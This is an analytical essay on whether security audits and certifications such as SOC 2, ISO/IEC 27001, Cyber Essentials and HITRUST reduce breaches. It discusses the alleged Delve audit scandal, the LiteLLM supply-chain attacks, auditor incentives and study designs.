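Auditors can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that they promise only "reasonable assurance" that the subject is free from material misstatement. That is the aim of an examination according to Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, a guide to the rules under which firms carry out SOC 2 work. The profession understands it as a high but not absolute level of assurance. A-LIGN warns in its opinion that people make mistakes and can get round controls, and that a control that worked last year may not work next year. It also restricts the report to readers who understand such limits, including the controls left to suppliers and customers.

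The answer works well for the eight late patches, because a sample that could reliably find them would cost several times as much, and eight in 400 might not be material. It also isn't the auditor's fault if a buyer reads only the opinion. The rules are unlikely to change soon. *Proposed attestation changes* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) reports that the AICPA's standards board has proposed new versions of the underlying standards, which would apply only to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029.

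It works less well for the forgotten server and the untested sandbox. Comparing the inventory with the cloud bill, or having the agent try to reach a forbidden address, takes an auditor an hour or two at most. Either check could reveal a failure that matters far more than a late patch. Auditors already have the authority to do both. Marlpit could also ask for the tests itself, and a large customer could make them a condition of the contract.

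## What did the Delve and LiteLLM cases show about audit quality?

In March 2026 an anonymous author alleged that Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, wrote auditors' conclusions before any auditor had tested anything. That would be much worse than an auditor honestly missing a late patch or a forgotten server. Delve denied the allegation. Days later, attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway whose makers had advertised SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 credentials obtained through Delve.

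The evidence against Delve is strong for the leaked draft reports and weaker for the finished ones. Even a thorough audit would probably not have stopped the attack on LiteLLM. Attackers broke into LiteLLM's release process again in October, after the company had rebuilt it.

### The accusation against Delve

Delve's software collects evidence for audits, and the company introduces customers to audit firms. In December 2025 hundreds of its customers received an anonymous email about a Delve spreadsheet that anyone could open, with links to their draft audit reports, which the sender called fraudulent. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed the leak a few days later but assured customers that their reports were still valid.

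By 19 March 2026 somebody calling themselves DeepDelver had published a long analysis of the leaked files. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) claims to work for a company that had used Delve and to have compared notes with other customers. DeepDelver mainly alleges that Delve gave customers ready-made evidence of things that had never happened, wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions, and passed the reports to firms that signed them without checking. The ready-made evidence allegedly included minutes of board meetings, a list of ten standard risks and three invented security incidents. DeepDelver also says Delve recorded passes for some employees at DeepDelver's company who had never done their security training or secured their laptops.

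DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 drafts in the leak, 259 of them for Type 2 reports. The same sentence about security software on laptops appeared in 493 of the drafts, and 492 had a sentence with the same grammatical mistake. Some drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and opinion before the customer had supplied a description of its company.

All 259 Type 2 drafts also stated that the auditor could not test four controls because the company had not suffered a security incident, made a significant change in key staff, had a cyber incident relevant to its insurance, or lost a customer.

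### Delve's reply

Delve answered on 20 March. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* makes five points:

- Delve does not carry out audits or issue reports. Its software gathers information, auditors review the evidence on a dashboard, and customers get a draft to edit. Licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report.
- Customers can choose any auditor or pick one from Delve's network. The firms in the network are independent and accredited, and other compliance platforms use them too.
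- Reports overlap because most platforms offer a fixed set of controls based on the AICPA's and ISO's standards. Delve uses templates that auditors provide and does not dictate the final reports.
- Pre-filled minutes, policies and forms are starting points, not evidence. Customers are responsible for reviewing, changing and finalising them.
- Delve's platform is automated and supports more than 120 integrations with other software, not the 14 alleged.

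Delve also said that it had more than 1,700 customers and that attacks like this came with a competitive industry. In a second statement, it repeated that it neither fakes evidence nor signs audit reports. It offered customers a free new audit by an independent, peer-reviewed firm, a free penetration test, and letters from auditors that they could show their own clients. It also promised to label its templates more clearly and let customers see its conversations with auditors.

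### Were the reports sound?

Delve's point about standard controls explains much of the repetition. Hundreds of small software companies that buy the same product will have similar policies, and an auditor could reasonably test them in similar ways. But it doesn't explain why every company went a few months without a notable event.

Suppose each of the 259 companies had a 95% chance of losing no customers during its three-month audit period, which is generous for a start-up. The chance that none of them lost a customer would be 0.95^259, or about one in 600,000. The entry on insurance is also odd, because an auditor can check whether a company has cyber insurance by asking for the policy, without waiting for an incident.

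Delve says auditors test the controls after the customer gets the draft, so a draft should not contain any test results. This weakens Delve's best defence, which is that these reports were drafts. DeepDelver also compared several finished reports with their drafts and found that only the auditor's digital signature had been added. An auditor who tested everything and found no problems might leave a draft alone, but it is hard to see how an auditor who did any real work would change nothing, not even to fill in the missing word in the sentence about security incidents.

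DeepDelver is an interested party. By its own account, the company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, kept quiet when Delve's software gave its clients false answers, and later lost deals. Some of DeepDelver's inferences also go too far. It treats an audit firm's American mailbox address and Indian staff as signs of fraud, although auditors in India can test controls as honestly as auditors in the United States. Where the firm is licensed and what it tested matter much more.

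This evidence suggests that the drafts were mass-produced with their conclusions already written, and buyers have good reason to doubt finished reports that came from the same process. It doesn't show how LiteLLM's own audits were done, because Delve's customers could choose their auditors. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) says that if the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real testing. Corporate Compliance Insights says buyers were right to ask Delve's customers for independent verification.

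A careful reader could have noticed some of the problems without the leak. DeepDelver found one draft in which the company claimed that the audit covered all five categories of the Trust Services Criteria, although the tests covered only security. Other drafts described the arrangements with the cloud host in identical words whether the host was Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Generic wording doesn't prove anything, but a Type 2 report with no details specific to the company should prompt a call to the auditor.

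### How the malicious code reached LiteLLM's users

The attack began with Trivy, a free and widely used vulnerability scanner made by Aqua Security. On 19 March, a group known as TeamPCP used one of the project's automated accounts to publish a malicious version, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). The group also tampered with 75 of the 76 labelled versions of the add-on that runs Trivy in automated builds.

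LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and packages its software, used Trivy to look for flaws. The pipeline automatically installed the compromised version of Trivy, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM says it believes the attack started there and that the attackers then uploaded two releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI, the public index Python users install packages from. The uploads bypassed the official release process. Researchers at Endor Labs found code in both releases that was not in LiteLLM's public source code, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*.

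The first release appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and PyPI quarantined both releases about 40 minutes later. The code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. Some people received it only because another AI tool installed LiteLLM for them. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image pins its packages to specific versions.

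In August the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. SC Media notes that these figures are a reconstruction of who was exposed and need independent verification. Another company, Hudson Rock, linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Both companies' figures suggest a large incident, but none of them is a count of confirmed break-ins.

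### Would a sound report have prevented it?

Several SOC 2 criteria applied to what went wrong in March. The table compares evidence an ordinary audit might accept with evidence that would have been relevant to this attack.

| Criterion | Evidence an auditor might accept | Evidence relevant to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| CC9.2, suppliers | Annual reviews of paid vendors | A list of every tool in the build pipeline, including free ones, with a fixed version for each |
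| CC8.1, changes | Approved tickets for a sample of releases | A match between every release on PyPI and an approved change to the source code |
| CC6.1, credentials | A list of staff with access to production | Settings that stop the scanner from reading the credentials used to publish releases |
| CC6.8, malicious software | Antivirus software on laptops | An alert when a release appears that the pipeline did not build |

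Using the Trivy scanner would probably have helped LiteLLM in an audit. CC7.1 requires a company to look for vulnerabilities. An auditor would expect to see a log of regular scans, but would have little reason to ask whether the scanner was safe.

Sampling tickets wouldn't have helped either, because the attack didn't involve one. After the attack, LiteLLM compared its PyPI releases from version 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with its source code and confirmed that they matched. An auditor could have made the same comparison in February and found no problem, because the releases hadn't been tampered with yet. Only the check on credentials could have dealt with the cause in advance. If an auditor had seen that the scanning job could reach the publishing credentials, LiteLLM might have separated the two.

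The criteria don't clearly require that separation or pinning the scanner to a fixed version, though, so LiteLLM could have done neither and still received a clean report. A Type 2 report also covers a period that has already ended, while the malicious releases came only five days after Trivy was poisoned. An honest audit might have made LiteLLM think harder about its build tools, but it probably wouldn't have done much more.

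LiteLLM's users had more control over their own exposure. If Marlpit had pinned its gateway to an exact version and waited a day or two before accepting a new one, it would have avoided the March releases. That delay would still fit a 14-day patch window. Its quarterly review would also have protected it, unless the review fell on the morning of 24 March. For an urgent security fix, an engineer may have to read the changes instead of waiting.

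### The second attack, in October

After the March attack, LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, hired Google's Mandiant to help investigate, and paused releases. In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), its chief executive and chief technology officer explained what had happened and how they planned to improve the release process. On 30 March the company published a clean version from a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks.

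On the same day, LiteLLM announced new SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits. It would work with Vanta, another compliance software company, and hire independent auditors for verification. The audits were still to come, so what happened next is not a fair test of the new auditors.

On 21 October attackers used LiteLLM's own pipeline to publish a malicious version 1.107.0. Early reports, including Help Net Security's, carried the company's suspicion that the attackers had got in through a recently patched flaw. Two days later the company corrected this. The cause was an old key, as explained by Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*:

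1. On 27 May somebody at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental tool for running AI agents. Colleagues soon noticed, removed the key from view and marked it for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.
2. On 10 October the attackers used the key to get into the tool, where they found a GitHub access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account. It gave them control of all the company's code.
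3. They used that access to steal the tokens of two engineers and credentials for several internal systems.
4. They used the owner's token to turn off restrictions on the release system and point it to their own code.
5. They started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The last step normally required approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. Jensen and Wang add that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

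An auditor could have caught the first failure. There should be a record that a key needed cancelling, and the auditor could ask an engineer to try the key and confirm that the tool rejected it, which takes a minute. But an auditor may not have thought to do so, because companies often leave experimental tools out of a system description, and a "closed" ticket looks much the same whether or not somebody finished the work. The key stayed valid for 136 days before the attackers used it.

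The release would have looked fine in an audit sample because one engineer's account started it and another's approved it, as the relaxed rule required. LiteLLM's pipeline had also signed the malicious version, so a customer who checked only the signature would presumably have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, an auditor would have had to ask why the company had stopped requiring the office device, who had agreed to that, and whether anybody had considered the risk. CC8.1 gives an auditor grounds to ask because it covers changes, including changes to the release rules.

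LiteLLM took roughly 80 minutes to notice. The malicious package stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and container images with general labels such as "latest" included it for about two and a half hours. Marlpit's one-day wait would have avoided this release as well. LiteLLM has since stopped storing the key it uses to sign releases and published another account of why its changes after March did not prevent the October attack.

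Both attacks therefore depended on credentials that had too many permissions and that other software or people could reach. A SOC 2 audit is supposed to cover this, but reviewing a list of employees is much easier than reviewing the tokens their tools leave in logs, settings and experimental projects.

### Who pays for speed

If Delve's critics are right, it profited by giving customers what they wanted. A company that needs a SOC 2 report to close a sale wants a clean one, quickly and cheaply. That company, rather than the buyers who rely on the report, chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who asks awkward questions may lose the next year's work.

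According to DeepDelver, Delve first quoted a customer $15,000 for SOC 2, then $13,000, and then $6,000 when the customer threatened to go elsewhere. The final price also included ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the testers had received all of it, they would have earned $30 an hour, with nothing left for either audit. DeepDelver says the test was an automated scan.

Compliance platforms add another incentive, because an audit firm that gets hundreds of clients through one platform has more reason to please the platform than to please any single client. DeepDelver estimates that over 99% of Delve's customers went to one of two firms during a six-month period. Delve says customers were free to go elsewhere. That may be true, but a start-up that has never had an audit will probably take the firm it is offered. Delve's free re-audits don't fix this, because Delve would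 again introduce the auditor.

Buyers contribute too. According to DeepDelver, quite a few large companies never opened the report and just ticked a box. Others asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and the company lost several deals because it couldn't answer them honestly. So some buyers do punish weak security, but only if they examine the evidence. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver, an accountant, declines to judge the allegations but expects demand for fast, cheap reports to keep growing. He argues that the market will suffer if the AICPA doesn't police the use of its logo.

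### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from pollution audits in India. In Gujarat, certain factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. As with SOC 2, the factory chose and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

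The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then went back to some factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how close their readings were to the engineers'.

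Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (airborne dust and soot). The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. In response to the more honest audits, factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

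This doesn't mean that half of SOC 2 reports are false. The Gujarat auditors were measuring something with a definite answer, and a false reading could protect a factory from a regulator's penalties. SOC 2 auditors mostly judge whether a company's controls are good enough, and the company has to answer to its customers. The researchers also changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements. Still, auditors doing the same job in the same state reported much more honestly when the factory no longer chose and paid them and somebody checked their work. Accountants are probably subject to the same pressure.

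### Do the AICPA's measures change the incentives?

The AICPA warned about fast and easy SOC 2 reports in February 2026, a month before DeepDelver's accusations. Such a warning may help buyers who already read reports and accountants who already want to do good work, but it does nothing about audit firms that make their money by working fast, or customers who only need a document to show to a buyer.

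The AICPA's May instructions to peer reviewers address this problem more directly, because they cover identical tests across clients and the leaked drafts show much the same pattern. A reviewer who compared two of the reports could have noticed that the results were the same, down to a missing word, and asked to see the evidence behind them.

Peer review is the closest SOC 2 comes to Gujarat's repeat measurements, but it is a weaker check. The engineers in Gujarat returned to the factory and measured the same chimney, while a peer reviewer mostly reads the audit firm's files, where invented board minutes could look as convincing as real ones. Reviews normally happen once every three years, so a firm that signs hundreds of reports a year can issue many between reviews, and a firm that isn't properly licensed may never be reviewed.

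The instructions also leave the audited company hiring and paying its auditor, and the audit firm generally hiring and paying its own peer reviewer. The AICPA could get closer to the Gujarat design by choosing some reports at random each year and sending someone to repeat a few tests at the client. For Marlpit, that could mean checking the gateway version on a running server or testing whether a credential marked as cancelled still works. The AICPA would have to persuade its members to pay for these checks.

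## Do audited organisations suffer fewer breaches?

Organisations with certain security certificates report fewer breaches or insurance claims than others, but this doesn't show that the certificate is the reason. The most favourable figures are for Cyber Essentials and HITRUST, which both set many of their technical requirements in advance. The bodies that publish those figures also promote the schemes. Research on ISO/IEC 27001 has mostly measured share prices. None of these figures or studies separates AI systems from other software.

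### How selection can look like protection

Comparing certified firms with uncertified ones can mislead, because firms choose whether to apply. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 firms, half are careful and half are careless. Each year 2% of the careful firms and 10% of the careless ones suffer a breach, whether or not they are certified. Careful firms find the audit easier, so 40% of them get certified, compared with 10% of the careless ones. As a result, 3.6% of certified firms suffer a breach each year, compared with 6.8% of uncertified firms, even though certification prevents no breaches.

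| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Breaches in a year | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 2,000 | 500 | 40 + 50 = 90 | 3.6% |
| Uncertified | 3,000 | 4,500 | 60 + 450 = 510 | 6.8% |

The certified firms have a 47% lower breach rate, although the certificate does not prevent any breaches. If careless firms were more likely to apply, perhaps because they had more to hide, and the two percentages were swapped, the breach rates would be 8.4% for certified firms and 5.2% for the rest.

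With these breach rates, though, selection could produce a gap of at most 80%, and only if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless.

Differences in detection can also distort the comparison. Suppose 6% of firms in each group suffer a breach, but certified firms discover and disclose 80% of their breaches and the others only 30%. Public data would show rates of 4.8% and 1.8%, and the certified firms would look worse because of their better monitoring. A firm may also seek certification because its customers demand it after a recent breach.

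### Opinions on how a company manages its controls

Most research on ISO/IEC 27001 certification looks at its financial effects. In *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen (2026) describe the findings of earlier work as mixed. Two studies, of 32 and 25 certified companies, found no significant benefit to share prices, but another, of 111 certification announcements, found a positive reaction. A study of 143 listed American firms found better profitability and labour productivity. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) also examines market reactions to Cyber Essentials certificates.

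The study closest to security, by Garg and colleagues, compares listed American firms that suffered breaches with others that didn't, to test whether a certificate reduces the risk of a share-price crash. They found that it doesn't remove that risk but may soften the market's reaction. Because the study starts from breaches, it can't show whether certified firms have fewer of them. A milder market reaction isn't evidence of better patching either, since investors are no more able than customers to see whether a company patches its servers.

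PECB, a certification body, reported that none of the companies with the largest data breaches of 2014 and 2015 held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. But by PECB's own figures, only about 24,000 companies worldwide held one in 2014. If 2% of the large firms at risk were certified and certification had no effect, a list of 20 breaches would still include no certified firm about 67% of the time (0.98^20).

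In a student thesis, Pandey compared certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches and concluded that the standard's controls on access, operations and suppliers matter most for prevention. This may help a company decide where to look first, but a sample of breached organisations can't give a breach rate. For example, finding that ten of the 40 were certified would be a bad sign for the standard if 5% of comparable firms held certificates, but a good sign if half did. Özmen and colleagues also note that a certificate can cover a single office, so a certified company may suffer a breach outside the audited part.

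A larger study, Westland's *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018), looked at audits under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404 of the Act makes listed companies review their controls over financial reporting, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on them. This is similar in form to a SOC 2 report. Westland matched these opinions with 213 publicly reported breaches at 184 of 3,398 listed firms between 2005 and 2015.

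Westland's results don't support his main conclusion that an adverse opinion raises the frequency of breaches by about 8.5%. The figure comes from a model of the number of days until a firm's next breach, in which effective controls were associated with a breach about 175 days sooner. His summary of the model reports the opposite. The estimate is also too uncertain to distinguish from zero (its standard error is 120 days), and the model explains 0.66% of the variation, which he misreads as two-thirds.

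Westland also states that auditors had given adverse opinions in 100% of payment-card breaches and about 33% of insider breaches, and favourable ones in 88% of breaches involving portable devices. These percentages appear to be regression coefficients (−0.995, −0.33 and 0.88) that he read as shares of breaches. Only the card result is statistically significant, and the full data include just 12 card breaches. That category excludes hacking and covers things like skimming devices attached to payment terminals.

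The opinions had almost no predictive value for hacking and malware, the category that matters most for an unpatched server. Westland found no significant difference in any of the managers' or auditors' opinions between firms that had suffered a breach and firms that hadn't. One reason may be that by 2009 only about 2% of auditors' opinions were adverse, too few to separate the safe firms from the others.

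This is weak evidence against SOC 2, because SOC 2 auditors examine security directly instead of financial reporting. A lot of data is also missing. Westland cites estimates that only 3% to 30% of breaches become public. But the study gives buyers no reason to assume that an accountant's favourable opinion of a company's controls predicts fewer break-ins.

### When weak applicants want the badge

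Certification can also attract untrustworthy applicants. In the 2000s, websites paid organisations such as TRUSTe for a privacy seal to show visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked about half a million popular sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up for each site's emails to count the spam and installed its downloads to look for spyware.

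| Group of sites | Number of sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without one | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without one | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained when he allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The share of untrustworthy members also seems to have grown, from none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 to 3.4% of its 1,554 members by January 2006, counting less popular sites as well. Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour.

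Edelman blames lax checks by TRUSTe, which relied mainly on applicants' own statements about themselves and earned a fee for each site it certified. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints over several years and concluded that none required any site to change anything. A seal like this is most valuable to sites that visitors would otherwise have reason to distrust.

BBBOnLine checked applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members look better in the table, with three bad sites where about seven would have been typical, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate was worse for sites with the seal, though that difference wasn't significant either. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants, so careful checking may have been hard to sell.

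TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, accepts that its tests only loosely match TRUSTe's rules. He argues that visitors care about spam and spyware whether or not the rules mention them, which is fair because few visitors would have read the rules.

A SOC 2 auditor is supposed to check far more than TRUSTe did, so the 5.4% figure can't be assumed to hold for SOC 2. The same mechanism could still affect any scheme in which applicants pay and the checker relies on their word. If the allegations about Delve are right, some SOC 2 reports were produced that way.

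### Schemes that fix the technical controls

The evidence for Cyber Essentials is more encouraging. The NCSC reported in 2023 that organisations with the certificate made 80% fewer insurance claims than organisations with the same policy and no certificate, according to Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the British government commissioned. The NCSC has since raised the figure to 92%, citing the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification.

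At the scheme's tenth anniversary, a minister said the UK government could now "prove" that it worked. A government press release in 2026 used similar language and the same 92% figure, this time for "last year". That may be a coincidence, or the government may be repeating an old number.

Insurance claims, unlike surveys, don't rely on people remembering whether they had a breach, but they can miss breaches. The free policy covers British organisations with a turnover below £20 million and pays up to £25,000. Some certified organisations told Pye Tait Consulting that they already had better cover, so they might claim on that instead. A percentage fall in claims is also hard to interpret without the number of claims, since a fall from 25 to two is much weaker evidence than a fall from 2,500 to 200.

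Selection is a more serious problem. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate at the end of February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, users said they would very likely have put the controls in place without the scheme, and the evaluators accept that these users may have been more inclined to take security seriously. Not all of them volunteered, though, as 35% said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it.

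Selection alone is unlikely to explain a 92% gap, because careful firms would have to make claims at less than a twelfth of the rate of careless ones even without the controls. Differences in size, industry or willingness to claim could explain some of the gap, but the certificate's controls probably prevent some attacks. The evaluation also cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet, while none were mitigated without them. That is evidence that the controls work, but it doesn't show how many certified firms keep them in place after the assessment.

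The rest of the evaluation mostly measures opinion. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Among users, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But organisations without the certificate were about as confident in their own security, which the evaluators attributed to likely overconfidence. When asked about incidents since they began using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, 8% of users said they had noticed a reduction and 57% said it was too difficult to judge.

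A large British wealth manager asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and the NCSC reports around 80% fewer security incidents. This case avoids some of the selection problem because the wealth manager asked the whole network, not only the firms that were keen. But incidents might have fallen without the certification, since the wealth manager may have introduced other safeguards too, and companies often start such programmes after an unusually bad year.

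HITRUST's figures look even better. According to HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026), 99.62% of the environments it had certified reported no breach in 2025. The report's four-year breach rate of 0.56% is the average of the annual rates (0.64%, 0.64%, 0.59% and 0.38%). An environment that stayed certified for all four years would have had about a 2.2% chance of at least one breach, which is still low.

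HITRUST doesn't rely entirely on customers to come forward. Their contracts oblige them to report breaches, outside assessors ask about breaches halfway through its two-year certificates, and HITRUST searches public sources for any that customers left out. The weakness is in the comparison. HITRUST sets its rate against surveys in which 40% or more of companies reported a breach, but these differ in several ways:

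- A HITRUST certificate covers a particular environment, while the surveys ask about whole companies. If Marlpit certified its production servers and an attacker broke into its payroll system, the survey would count the breach and HITRUST wouldn't.
- The British government survey that HITRUST cites asks about any "breach or attack", so an attack that failed can count.
- Two of the surveys, as HITRUST describes them, give no period, so a company might count a breach from years ago.

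HITRUST also checked the 50 largest breaches that American healthcare organisations reported to the government in 2025, and found that none had occurred in an environment it had certified. As with PECB's list, that means little unless we know what share of comparable environments held the certificate. HITRUST's data don't include a comparable uncertified group, although it claims "statistically proven outcomes". The check does make it unlikely that its certified environments had many undisclosed large breaches. HITRUST sells the certificates, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the count.

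### Do fixed controls work better than certified processes?

The figures somewhat favour schemes that prescribe specific controls over those that don't. Reported rates of claims or breaches are low for both Cyber Essentials and HITRUST, while Sarbanes-Oxley opinions gave almost no information about hacking, and the studies of ISO/IEC 27001 that Özmen and colleagues list don't measure breach rates. But no study compares the number of breaches at similar firms under each kind of scheme, and schemes with good figures have more reason to publish them.

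The most direct comparison comes from Pye Tait Consulting, which found 53 organisations that had ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials technical controls. With so few organisations, the true share could easily be anywhere from 29% to 55%. The answers are also self-reported, and an organisation may have had a good reason for choosing different controls. Still, if the controls are as effective as the 2015 study suggests, a good number of firms with a certified security process are missing basic protection.

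The reason to prefer fixed controls for patching is mostly practical. An assessor can check a 14-day limit, and VulnCheck's data suggest that meeting it prevents some break-ins. The figures don't help much with isolating AI agents, because Cyber Essentials is aimed at common, unsophisticated attacks from the internet, not at instructions planted in a customer's project.

### The missing study on AI

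None of this research measures AI deployments, SOC 2 reports or ISO/IEC 42001 certificates separately. Edelman and Westland published before ISO/IEC 42001 existed. HITRUST reports one breach rate for all certified environments, with no separate figure for its AI security certificate. A lower rate of insurance claims among small British organisations is weak evidence of whether an attacker could get a coding agent to leak passwords.

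A better study would choose at random which companies get certified first. A large buyer or insurer could find companies that run AI agents and want ISO/IEC 42001 certification, pay for half of them to get it now, and make the others wait two years. Because all the companies would want the certificate and be assigned at random, the two groups should be equally careful on average. The buyer or insurer could also assign other companies to a technical scheme such as Cyber Essentials Plus, to compare the two approaches.

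The researchers would need to count breaches the same way for every company, ideally without knowing which ones were certified. They could use public filings. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) identifies 1,969 separate breaches in American filings for the first half of 2026. Researchers should count breaches rather than people affected, because a single attack, on the learning system Canvas, accounted for nearly 80% of the 343 million people in those filings. They would also need the companies' own records, since a theft of Marlpit's source code or gateway keys might not have to be reported under a law about personal data.

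Breaches are rare, so the study would have to be large. If 5% of uncertified companies suffered a breach each year and certification halved that rate, the researchers would need about 900 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. If certification only cut the rate to 4%, they would need about 6,700 in each. The wealth manager's 2,800 partners would have been enough to detect a halving if the firm had asked a randomly chosen half of them to certify a year before the rest.

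Researchers could test the controls directly with far fewer companies. With permission, they could run the kind of attack test that AIUC-1 requires and see whether each company's agent sends a dummy password to an outside address. If 40% of uncertified agents and 20% of certified ones did so, about 80 companies in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The researchers could also check how soon each company patched its serving framework. These tests would give buyers the information they want about isolation and patching, though they wouldn't count actual breaches.

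A cheaper option is for HITRUST to use the assessments it already reviews to identify companies that narrowly passed or narrowly failed, then track breaches in both groups. These companies should be similar in most other respects. If those that passed later had clearly fewer breaches, that would be much better evidence that certification reduces breaches than a comparison with general surveys. HITRUST would have to persuade the companies that didn't pass to keep reporting their breaches.
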